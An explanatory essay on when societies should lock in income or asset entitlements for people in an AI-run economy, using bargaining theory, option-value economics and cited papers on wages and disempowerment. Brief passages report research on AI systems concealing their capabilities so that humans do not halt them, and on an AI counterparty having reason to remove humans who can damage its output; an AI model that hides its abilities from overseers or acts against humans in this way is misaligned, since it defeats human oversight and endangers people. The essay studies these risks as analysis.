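# When to fix human entitlements in an AI-run economy: early commitment or waiting

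## The choice between fixing an entitlement now and waiting

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems do most of the productive work and make most of the business decisions. No country has one today, but politicians, companies and researchers have begun to argue about what people would live on if one arrived. Most households now live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages. The game-theoretic paper *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economic models in which, once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. One remedy would be an entitlement, which is a claim on income, assets or output that its holder can enforce without bargaining for it again.

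A society that wants such an entitlement has to decide when to settle its terms. If it settles them now, it will know little about the economy they are meant for and may be stuck with the wrong ones. If it waits, it will probably know more, but the people who want the entitlement may by then have too little power to get one.

### The parties and the claim

The human side, meaning the people who would hold the entitlement, might be the citizens of one country, the workers of one industry or everyone alive. The counterparty is whoever must honour the entitlement. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni notes, the counterparty is the people who control it. It could also be a state. Malaysia's prime minister has told two ministries to study a fund that might pay citizens a share of the gains from AI, though, as Lowyat.NET reported in *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, the government has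 yet to say who would finance it or who would qualify. More speculatively, the counterparty could be AI systems acting for themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, discusses corporations through which AI systems would use assets. It grants that such arrangements may leave AI systems in control of a large part of the economy, but expects humans to keep the vote and the power to regulate.

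Proposals already differ on what the claim would consist of. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to Fortune (2026), the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and sets up a seven-member commission to represent the public's interest in them. Sanders expects an annual dividend of 5%, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a smaller stake of 5% in six large companies. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that his fund would run down over time, whereas Norway's renews itself from its own returns. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes public warrants, which are rights to buy shares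 at a preset price. That price would be so high that the warrants pay only if AI companies succeed enormously at replacing labour.

Some promises fall outside the definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a wholly owned company to which the board may add more shares, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) adds that shareholders must still approve the plan. The pledge may be generous, but on those terms nobody outside the company gains an enforceable right, so the people it is meant to help would have to rely on the company's continued goodwill.

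### How either choice becomes permanent

Fixing terms means making them very hard to change, while leaving them open means postponing the choice or keeping the right to make it again. An ordinary statute falls between the two because the next legislature can repeal it, though voters who receive a cheque every year may make repeal politically difficult.

Entrenchment fixes terms by law, for example by requiring a large majority to amend a constitution or the consent of every signatory to amend a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the last significant international agreement on outer space, which has stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. Property also fixes terms, because once people have sold the shares a government gave them, the government can undo the result only by expropriating the buyers. Forethought's essay *Should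 We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people, who were living through hyperinflation and had no experience of equity markets, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth.

One side can also lose the power to reopen terms that formally remain open. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, which arguably let governments sign without knowing what Antarctic resources were worth. But a review clause protects a party only if it still has bargaining power at the time of the review. Forethought warns that if the other side has grown much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect that.

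Having no agreement at all carries the same danger. The bargaining window is the period in which the human side still has enough leverage to obtain an entitlement, and missing it can be as irreversible as signing the wrong treaty. Postponement is cautious for many decisions because it commits nobody to anything. But if the human side puts off this bargain until the counterparty no longer needs or fears it, the human side will receive whatever the counterparty chooses to give, and can't go back to when it could have asked for more. A benevolent counterparty might still give a great deal, but nobody could make it do so.

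### Leverage and the disagreement point

Leverage is what the human side can withhold from the other party, or make it lose, if they reach no agreement. In Mohseni's model, it depends only on how much the AI relies on what humans supply, such as labour and chips, and how much humans can damage its output if bargaining fails. The disagreement point is what each party gets in that case. A small invented example shows how leverage and the disagreement point are related.

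Suppose the counterparty and the human side can produce 100 units of output if they cooperate. Alone, the counterparty would produce 60 and the human side would be left with 20. These figures are their disagreement points. The human side's leverage is the 40 units that would be lost without it. The disagreement points total 80, so an agreement yields a surplus of 20. If the parties are equally good at bargaining, they split the surplus evenly and the human side gets 30 in total. Now suppose the counterparty improves until it can produce 75 alone, while cooperation still produces 100. The human side's leverage falls to 25, the surplus falls to 5, and the human side gets 22.5.

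This arithmetic leaves out what people had before AI. If the human side used to have 35, an agreement that gives it 30 leaves people poorer than they were, even though both parties prefer it to no agreement. Mohseni bases his argument on this possibility, since bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and that point can be below people's old standard of living. Even without a war, AI systems or their owners could push it there by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. Mohseni concedes that the disagreement point does not fall below what people had if the counterparty can get all it wants without taking any of it, because people then keep what they had even if they fail to reach a deal.

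Leverage also varies between groups of people. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. The sole maker of an essential chip is therefore in a strong position, but a hundred million office workers competing for the same tasks are in a weak one unless they act together. Voting is one way to do that, so it matters whether political power outlasts economic power. *How to Count AIs* assumes that it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people who lose their economic leverage also lose political and social influence, because wealth concentrated among AI owners could turn into concentrated political power. If that is right, a voting majority gives people less protection than it seems to, and they have less time to bargain.

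### Three things that change with time

The case for waiting is that people learn more about the coming economy. They may find out whether profits pile up in a few AI companies or spread to everyone who uses the technology, and whether energy or land becomes the scarce resource. But this learning is not guaranteed. Mohseni derives conditions under which highly capable AI systems conceal their capability because they expect people to halt them if it shows. Testing then reveals nothing just when people need to know.

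Meanwhile, most writers expect human leverage to fall. Mohseni assumes this without claiming to prove it. He allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent of humans.

Finally, it will become clearer who will come out ahead. At present no government, company or household can be sure of being among the winners, so even an eventual winner has a selfish reason to agree to share, as a kind of insurance, but that reason disappears once the result is known.

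These changes can happen independently, though arguments about timing often treat them as one. A court ruling might settle who controls the leading AI companies without helping anyone predict what the economy will look like in twenty years. A breakthrough in robotics might end the dependence on human workers while ownership was still unsettled. Waiting is attractive when knowledge grows quickly while ownership and human leverage hardly change, but there is little reason to wait when people are losing leverage and learning little.

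Two views of timing emphasize different changes. The first is that humanity should put off lasting decisions until it understands far more about the world and its own values. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who imagines a "Long Reflection" in which people take their time to work out what they truly want.

The opposing view is that some agreements are possible only while none of the parties knows how things will turn out. Forethought says people make such deals "early, or never".

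The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Ord places the reflection he proposes after humanity has secured its long-term potential, so he assumes that the power to choose survives the delay. Forethought accepts that it is generally important to delay major decisions, and argues for early deals as an exception that needs safeguards. In practice, they differ over whether a given entitlement will still be obtainable later, which is partly a question of fact.

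### A worked case

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. The human side can ask for one of two designs, A or B. Design A might be a shareholding in AI companies, which suits an economy where those companies keep the profits. Design B might be a fixed share of all tax revenue, which suits an economy where the gains spread widely. Exactly one design will suit the economy that arrives, and the probability is 0.6 that it is A and 0.4 that it is B. Each design is worth 100 to the human side if it suits that economy and 50 if it does not.

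The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For fixing A now it is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

The expected value of fixing B now is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. If the human side had to choose today, it would therefore fix A, with a 40% chance of getting 50 when B would have given it 100.

Most people are risk-averse about their livelihood, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Expected value doesn't account for this preference. In Forethought's example, Bob has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 10, an average of 55. He values resources on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase matters equally to him, and he would accept a guaranteed 31.6 in place of the gamble. On Bob's scale, design A, fixed now, is worth a guaranteed amount of about 76. The worked case keeps the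 figure of 80, which assumes the human side is indifferent to risk.

The 0.6 is more of a problem, because someone has to estimate it. Deep uncertainty means that decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that A suits at 0.9, and another at 0.2. Fixing A is worth 95 by the first adviser's estimate. By the second's, it is worth 60 and fixing B is worth 90, so the two advisers recommend different designs from the same table. A third may object that neither design suits, because AI systems will own most of the assets themselves and neither shares in companies nor tax revenue will reach people. Averaging the first two estimates would not address that objection, since both assume that one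 of the designs will suit.

The case so far leaves out timing. To add it, the decision-maker first estimates what waiting is worth, meaning how likely it is that news will arrive in time to show that B is the better design. Weighing that against an estimate of how fast human leverage is falling gives a date for acting. Agreements that are possible only before the winners are known need separate treatment, since the chance to make them can pass while humans still have leverage. The decision-maker then has to settle how to decide if nobody trusts the probabilities, how much to fix and how much to leave open, and finally whether the agreement will hold once the counterparty is strong enough to break it. After these steps, the decision-maker can test actual proposals for sharing AI wealth.

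## Working out what waiting is worth

The standard argument for waiting comes from the economics of wild land. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected benefits of developing a valley with those of preserving it, and favours whichever are larger. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, argued that this comparison is biased towards development. A government that preserves the valley this year can still develop it next year, when it may know more, but it cannot reverse a decision to flood the valley for a reservoir once it has done so.

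### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) puts the argument in a simple form with two periods, now and later. In each period, the owner of a tract of land decides whether to develop it, and development is permanent. The owner knows what each use of the land would yield now, but later yields depend on a fact not yet known, θ, such as whether some plant on the land will prove useful to farmers. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

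Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the benefits of preserving and of developing in the first period, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) the benefits in the second, and E an expected value. Suppose the owner preserves the land now. If no news about θ will arrive, she has to choose its later use on averages alone, and preserving now is worth

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If she will learn θ before she chooses again, she can pick the better use in every case, and preserving now is worth

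B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

News never lowers the value of preserving, because an owner who chooses a use after hearing it does at least as well as one who must choose beforehand. The difference between the value of preserving with news and without it is the quasi-option value, which is the value of what people can learn by postponing an irreversible choice. News doesn't change the value of developing at once, since that leaves no later choice to make. The prospect of learning can therefore only favour preservation, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

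Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of corn found high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant grows back every year, and breeders might use that trait to make corn cheaper to grow. In a partly hypothetical calculation, they assumed only a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would yield any benefit. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preserving the land and $3.111 billion from developing it. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, and an owner who took it into account would develop the land only if the immediate gain exceeded that amount.

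Waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn more before choosing again. The possible outcomes must also differ enough to change the decision. In the OECD's forest example in *Quasi-option value*, preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while preserving it now and developing it later is worth 140 in both cases. News about the forest is useful because 140 lies between 60 and 320. If the low figure were 150, the owner would preserve the forest whatever she learned. Irreversibility matters because an owner who could restore the land cheaply would lose little by building first and finding out afterwards. The OECD chapter also notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved.

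Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the owner learns does not depend on whether she develops the land. That is reasonable for a wild plant, which botanists learn about by studying it rather than by clearing its habitat. It is doubtful for entitlements, because people may find out how a dividend from AI companies affects work, prices or politics only by paying one. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point out that the case for delay can fail when some development yields information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop part of the land. A government that cannot decide between a permanent dividend and none might therefore learn most from a small, temporary one.

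### Full learning in the worked case

In the worked case, fixing either design corresponds to developing the land, and waiting corresponds to preserving it. Fixing A now is worth 80. Suppose the human side can instead wait, at no cost, until it knows for certain which design suits the economy. It will then fix A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and it will get 100 either way:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100.

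Waiting adds 20, all of it from the 40% of cases in which the human side would have fixed A and regretted it.

That figure depends on how permanent the choice is. If the human side could exchange A for B later at a loss of 5, fixing A now would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 98, and waiting would add only 2. The figure also depends on how sure people already are. If p is the probability that A suits, full learning adds 50 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. This reaches its maximum of 25 when the two designs are equally likely to suit. The adviser who put p at 0.9 would value full learning at 5, and the one who put it at 0.2 would value it at 10.

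### Signals that are sometimes wrong

Nobody is likely to learn for certain which design suits. A more realistic prospect is a few years of company accounts, or an official inquiry, that points to one design and may be mistaken. Suppose such a signal is right 80% of the time, whichever design suits. It will point to A in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases, and A will really suit in 48 of those 56, which is a probability of about 0.86. It will point to B in the other 44%, and B will suit in 32 of those 44, a probability of about 0.73. Either way the human side does best to follow the signal, so it ends up with the right design 80% of the time:

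0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

Waiting for this signal adds 10, half of what certainty would add.

If accuracy falls to 60%, the signal points to B in 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, and B suits in half of them. The human side then has no reason to switch from A. Following the signal would give it 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, the same as choosing A today. A signal this accurate adds nothing because the human side already has a guess that is right 60% of the time. Above 60%, each further percentage point of accuracy adds half a unit.

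Weak signals can be useful in combination. If two 60% signals err independently and both point to B, the probability that B suits rises to 0.6, and the human side should switch. Both signals point to B in 24% of cases, and the pair adds 2.4 even though either signal alone adds nothing. One year of company accounts might therefore be useless for the decision and several years useful, provided the later accounts do not simply repeat earlier errors.

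People who start from different odds can value the same signal differently. The adviser who thinks A is 90% likely to suit would fix A even after an 80% signal pointed to B, so he gains nothing by waiting for it. The adviser who gives A only a 20% chance would be indifferent about switching to A even if the signal favoured it, so she gains nothing either. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would gain 10 by waiting. An estimate of what waiting is worth can be no more reliable than the probabilities that go into it, which is a problem when nobody trusts them.

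### An investment whose value keeps moving

In the two-period model all the news arrives at once, but information about AI keeps arriving, and any month's news may be good or bad. Economists handle this by treating the chance to make an irreversible investment as an option, a right to buy an asset at a set price whenever the holder chooses. McDonald and Siegel worked out the best time to use such a right in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the approach to a wide audience.

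Let V be the present value of everything the investment would bring in if the investor made it today, and let I be its cost. V changes according to

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Over a short time dt, V grows at an average rate α, and a random shock dz pushes it up or down. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks. At a volatility of 0.2, V's growth over a year typically differs from its average by about 20 percentage points. The investor discounts the future at a rate ρ, which must exceed α for the problem to have a solution. The difference, δ = ρ − α, is the payout rate, which represents the yearly income the investor forgoes by waiting, as a share of V.

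An investor who waits until V reaches some level C gains C − I at that moment. A higher C means a larger gain and a longer wait. By a standard result on random processes, one unit of money that arrives when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0.

The investor therefore chooses C to make (C − I)(V/C)^β as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the threshold

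C* = [β/(β − 1)] × I.

Since β/(β − 1) is greater than 1, an investor who acts as soon as value exceeds cost acts too early. With a discount rate of 0.04, a payout rate of 0.04 and a volatility of 0.2, α is zero and the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2. This makes β equal to 2, so value must reach twice the cost before she should invest. If V equals I, she would gain nothing by investing today, but her option to wait is worth (2I − I) × (½)² = I/4. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also find that, for reasonable parameter values, it is optimal to wait until benefits are twice the costs.

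The factor of two is far from a general law. With the discount rate still at 0.04, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Volatility | Payout rate | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.4 |

More volatility raises the threshold because an investor who waits can invest if the value rises and decline if it falls. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the investor gives up more income by waiting. McDonald and Siegel also find that a risk of the investment's value suddenly dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the investment that had to reach twice its cost also carried a 4% yearly risk of becoming worthless, the threshold would fall to about 1.6 times its cost.

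### Value and cost when the investment is an agreement

McDonald and Siegel apply their method to a public decision, whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. V is the present value of the canal's future benefits, and the cost I includes both construction spending and the recreation that visitors would lose. For an entitlement, V is the present value of the income the human side expects from it, reduced for the chance that the counterparty will not pay. The cost I is whatever the human side gives in exchange, perhaps a promise not to strike, permission to build data centres, or a waiver of other claims. I excludes the lost freedom to pick a better design later, because the threshold already allows for it.

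The payout rate depends on when the entitlement starts to pay. Postponing a dividend that would start at once, such as the one Sanders expects, costs people income for each year of delay. Citizens Union's public warrants would pay late, if at all, so people would lose little income by obtaining them later. Volatility is harder to estimate because nobody trades entitlements of this kind and so there is no price history. Any threshold calculated for an actual proposal would therefore rest largely on a guess.

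A more serious difficulty is that the deal needs the counterparty's consent. McDonald and Siegel let both the value and the cost of an investment fluctuate, and show that the investor should act when the ratio of value to cost, V/I, is high enough. Suppose AI systems improve steadily. The output on which people would hold a claim grows, and they give up less by promising not to strike, because strikes achieve less. The ratio rises, and by the formula the deal looks better every year. But once strikes have stopped working, the promise is worth little to the counterparty too, which may then refuse to sign. The investment model leaves out this possibility because it assumes the investor can act alone, as a firm can when it builds on a plot it owns.

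### Gross and net value

Environmental and financial economists both speak of option value, but they measure different things. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the two measures. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker postpones. It equals the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without learning. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of postponing, given that the decision-maker will learn. It equals the value of the best plan when she can postpone and learn minus the value of the best plan when she must act now or never. This second measure is the option value of waiting, and it cannot be negative because she is free not to postpone.

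An example from Dixit and Pindyck shows how far apart the two figures can be. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth 773, so the net value of being able to wait is 173. In *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), the quasi-option value of the same factory is 227. The difference of about 55 is the cost of delay, because building next year without any news would be worth 545 instead of 600.

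In the worked case, the quasi-option value and the option value of waiting are equal if delay does not reduce later results. Postponing is worth 100 with full learning and 80 without learning, since the human side would then fix A later, so the quasi-option value is 20. The best plan without postponement is also worth 80, so the option value of waiting is 20 as well. If delay took 5 off every later result, the quasi-option value would still be 20 (95 − 75), but the option value of waiting would fall to 15 (95 − 80). If delay took off 25, the human side would do best to fix A at once, so the option value of waiting would be zero, while the quasi-option value would still be 20.

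A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that people should wait. *What's the Option?* (2013), an earlier version of Traeger's paper, shows how to use it correctly. One adds this value to the value of being able to act later without any news, and waits only if the total exceeds what acting now would gain over never acting. If delay reduces the payoff by 25 and people who never obtain an entitlement get nothing, the total is 20 + 55 = 75, which is less than the 80 from fixing A today.

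Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the more straightforward decision rule and the quasi-option value more informative about what is at stake. The 2015 paper on the finance framework finds only limited use for the quasi-option value in applied work. For entitlements, both are worth calculating, because how much people will learn and how much they will lose by waiting depend on different facts, and someone may have decent evidence about only one of them. Sources do not use the two names consistently, however. The OECD chapter, for instance, uses "quasi-option value" for the net gain over the better of the immediate choices.

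### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Preserving the valley keeps every choice open, but no policy on accumulating pollutants does. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so this year's emissions do damage that no later policy can quickly undo. But a country that replaces its coal plants with gas plants can't get its money back if warming turns out milder than it feared. Kolstad (1996) studied this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Uncertainty gives people a reason to emit less now, in case the harm is permanent, and also a reason to invest less in pollution control now, in case the money is wasted.

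Saphores and Carr model a planner who can cut emissions once, at a cost she can't recover, and ask how much pollutant should accumulate before she does. The amount of pollutant fluctuates at random. When the fluctuations are small, a little more uncertainty can make her act earlier or later, depending on how the cost of the cut compares with the damage it would prevent. When they are large enough, she should cut at once, because damage rises faster than the amount of pollutant. Wider fluctuations therefore raise the expected damage without limit, while the cost of the cut stays the same. Saphores and Carr contrast this with Pindyck's earlier finding that more uncertainty favours delay when the uncertainty is in the social cost of the pollution instead of its quantity.

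An entitlement is more like the pollutant than the valley, because a bad design and a loss of leverage can both be permanent. Since both sides of the argument can truthfully point to an irreversible loss, irreversibility alone does not determine when to act. They have to compare the size and likelihood of the two losses. Saphores and Carr's finding that great uncertainty calls for immediate action does not apply directly, because it relies on damage having no upper limit, and the human side in the worked case can lose at most 100.

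Their comparison with Pindyck is more useful here because it suggests asking what people are uncertain about. In the worked case, doubt about which design will suit is a reason to wait, while the risk that the counterparty will soon stop bargaining is a reason to act. Under the broader condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for staying flexible holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Designs that the human side can no longer obtain don't add to that flexibility.

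### News that should not count

Counting everything people would like to know can overstate the value of waiting. Suppose the human side could learn today whether the AI-run economy will be twice as rich as expected. If it will be, every figure in the worked case doubles, so the design that suits is worth 200 and the other 100. Design A is still the better bet. The forecast may help people decide how hard to bargain, but it has no value for choosing between A and B, however accurate it is. One way to check whether news is worth waiting for is to ask what the human side would sign after each possible outcome. If the answer is always the same, the human side has no reason to wait for that news.

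The other common mistake is to count information that comes too late. If the human side learns for certain which design suits it only after the counterparty stops bargaining, it must choose on the same odds as today, and waiting adds nothing. With an even chance that the knowledge arrives in time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, so it adds 10 instead of 20, before subtracting any losses from delay. The deadline must also leave time to act, so a country that needs two years to pass a constitutional amendment must have its answer at least two years before bargaining ends.

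## Estimating how fast human leverage is falling

How long the counterparty stays willing to bargain depends on human leverage. That leverage comes mainly from people's work, votes, property and ability to shut down AI systems. These sources may decline at different times, and some may grow for a while.

### Where leverage comes from

Workers have leverage because an employer loses output when they strike or resign. This leverage falls as machines take over their tasks, but it may rise for workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do. If companies are rushing to build data centres and only electricians can connect them, electricians can ask for more than they could before the boom.

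Voters can tax AI companies or forbid what they do, whether or not the companies need their labour. They may lose that power if the companies can credibly threaten to move abroad, or if a government can carry out its decisions without officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. But voters who have no strong opinion about AI today could also form one and start using that power.

Property gives its owners leverage because they can refuse to sell it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour makes factories, data centres and other non-human inputs more important relative to people. A family that owns land beside a power station may therefore gain leverage while a family that owns only its skills loses it. But a title deed is worth something only while somebody enforces it. In response to the economist Robin Hanson's view that people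 could live on retirement income from their property under a law that all parties accept, Mohseni argues that everything would then depend on whoever enforces that law.

People can also do damage, for instance by cutting off a data centre's electricity or blocking chip shipments. This is easier while a few factories make the most important chips, and will be harder once data centres generate their own power and robots maintain them.

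### How much the counterparty would pay

Mohseni reduces all this to a few quantities. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without human help, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The damage humans can do, γ, is the output they could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human help. The share humans need, x_h, is the fraction of all resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI.

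The last of these depends on how useful resources become in human hands. In the model, people who receive a share x of all resources get a payoff of

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of those resources compared with the time before AI. Back then people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach the same payoff whenever sx = 1, which makes x_h equal to 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them, and x_h is 0.2.

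A counterparty that cares nothing about people will give up no more than it gains from their help, and that gain is the fraction 1 − θ of its output. Exchange alone can therefore keep people at their old standard of living only while

θ < 1 − x_h.

This assumes that the share needed to sustain human labour and institutions is no larger than x_h. With x_h at 0.2, exchange can be enough until θ reaches 0.8. At θ = 0.7 the counterparty would give up as much as 0.3 of the resources, more than people need. At θ = 0.85 it would give up at most 0.15, so no voluntary deal could restore what people had.

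Humans' ability to do damage raises the most the counterparty would pay to 1 − θ + γ. If γ is 0.1, the limit on θ rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Between those two values, the counterparty is paying to avoid harm and would do better if there were no humans to deal with, so it would have a strong reason to remove the threat. And because γ is a fraction of output, it shrinks unless the threat grows with the economy. Sabotage that destroys 100 units of output removes a tenth of what an AI economy of 1,000 units produces, but only a hundredth if the economy grows to 10,000.

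These limits are upper bounds, and people may get much less. A counterparty has more bargaining power if it is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself more firmly. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only what they would have had without a deal, or the minimum that keeps them working if that is higher. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half of what they had before AI, and less than half would be enough to keep them working. They would then get half, even if the counterparty depended on them completely.

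Mohseni traces one illustrative path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together and s is 3. Exchange could in principle protect people until θ reaches about 0.67, but they fall below their old standard at about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a deal that preserved the old standard was possible in 62%, and bargaining produced such a deal in 37%. He warns that these percentages are not probabilities, since they depend on the ranges he chose. The results suggest that people can lose the chance to bargain for their old standard well before AI can do without them.

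### Who has the leverage

Interchangeable suppliers undercut one another, so leverage belongs to whoever controls an input the counterparty cannot buy elsewhere. In Mohseni's example calculation, 5% of the population controls the computing the AI depends on. This group stays above its pre-AI standard until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody.

The other 95% need the AI's goodwill much sooner. Let α be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own output. The majority keeps its old standard at θ = 0.5 only if α is at least 0.81, and at θ = 0.9 only if α is at least 0.96. The gap between the two groups comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's figures for both, the majority would need no goodwill at θ = 0.5. If the counterparty is a group of people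 who control AI, α stands for how much they care about everyone else.

This matters for plans to restrain AI by controlling chips and data centres. A government that controls them can bargain hard, but its citizens benefit only if they have some leverage over the government.

The proof of the undercutting result assumes that the AI needs the input from only one of several groups. If the economy instead needs every worker it can find for some task, employers have to compete for workers, and pay can rise without a union.

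### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what happens to people if AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, becomes harder to hurt and can make a breakdown more damaging for humans. He assumes that growing capability causes all these changes. Two developments would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The model includes no date for either. For most of its results, he treats humanity and AI each as a single party, although real companies, states and AI systems compete.

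### Wages as a guide to leverage

Wages may be an unreliable measure of human leverage because automation can push them up or down, even though employers pay more for help that they cannot easily replace. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. This raises output and tends to raise wages, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower wages.

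If the amounts of capital and labour stay fixed, wages first rise and then fall as machines take over more tasks. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, and the economy can't easily make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Because wages would be highest just before they collapse, anyone who took high wages as proof of lasting leverage would wait too long.

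Investment can soften the fall by giving each worker more capital to work with. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation after which many hard tasks remain. Wages collapse but later recover as capital accumulates, so a fall in labour's leverage need not be permanent. If a society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from these differing scenarios that economic policy has to be adaptive.

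Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy where computers can do all valuable work. In his model, as in some others, the cost of computing sets a ceiling on wages. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing faster than the population.

Yet total wages do not fall below what they were before full automation. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as people used to. In a competitive economy, they must be paid at least what they could make there, because otherwise the economy would gain if they left. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* because he thinks such resources will eventually become the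 constraint. He sees about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, but notes that people might still live well on dividends or welfare.

Even if Restrepo is right about wages, people in his economy could earn more than ever and still have almost no leverage. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped, but that in the world he models "we would not be missed". What people produce there simply adds to what computers produce, so a general strike would reduce output only by labour's share of income, or 5% if wages are 5% of national income. A general strike today would reduce output by far more than labour's share, because most machines need people to run them.

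How fast human leverage falls depends on what holds automation back. Restrepo finds that wages in each occupation move gradually if computing power is scarce. If the obstacle is missing algorithms, an occupation's wages drop suddenly when machines master its last task. In that case, a union might have no time to negotiate between the first clear warning and losing its bargaining position.

### When states no longer need taxpayers

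In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would keep serving voters who produced nothing, so the vote may not make up for economic weakness. By Mohseni's account, they argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces both. They think people could lose their influence without any single breakthrough or openly hostile AI. If so, there might be no event from which the public could tell that its time to bargain was running out.

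Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares the problem with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor. A government that lives on mineral revenue has little reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy, because it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's trillions of dollars' worth of resources. They fear that governments and companies will neglect people in the same way once AI produces the wealth.

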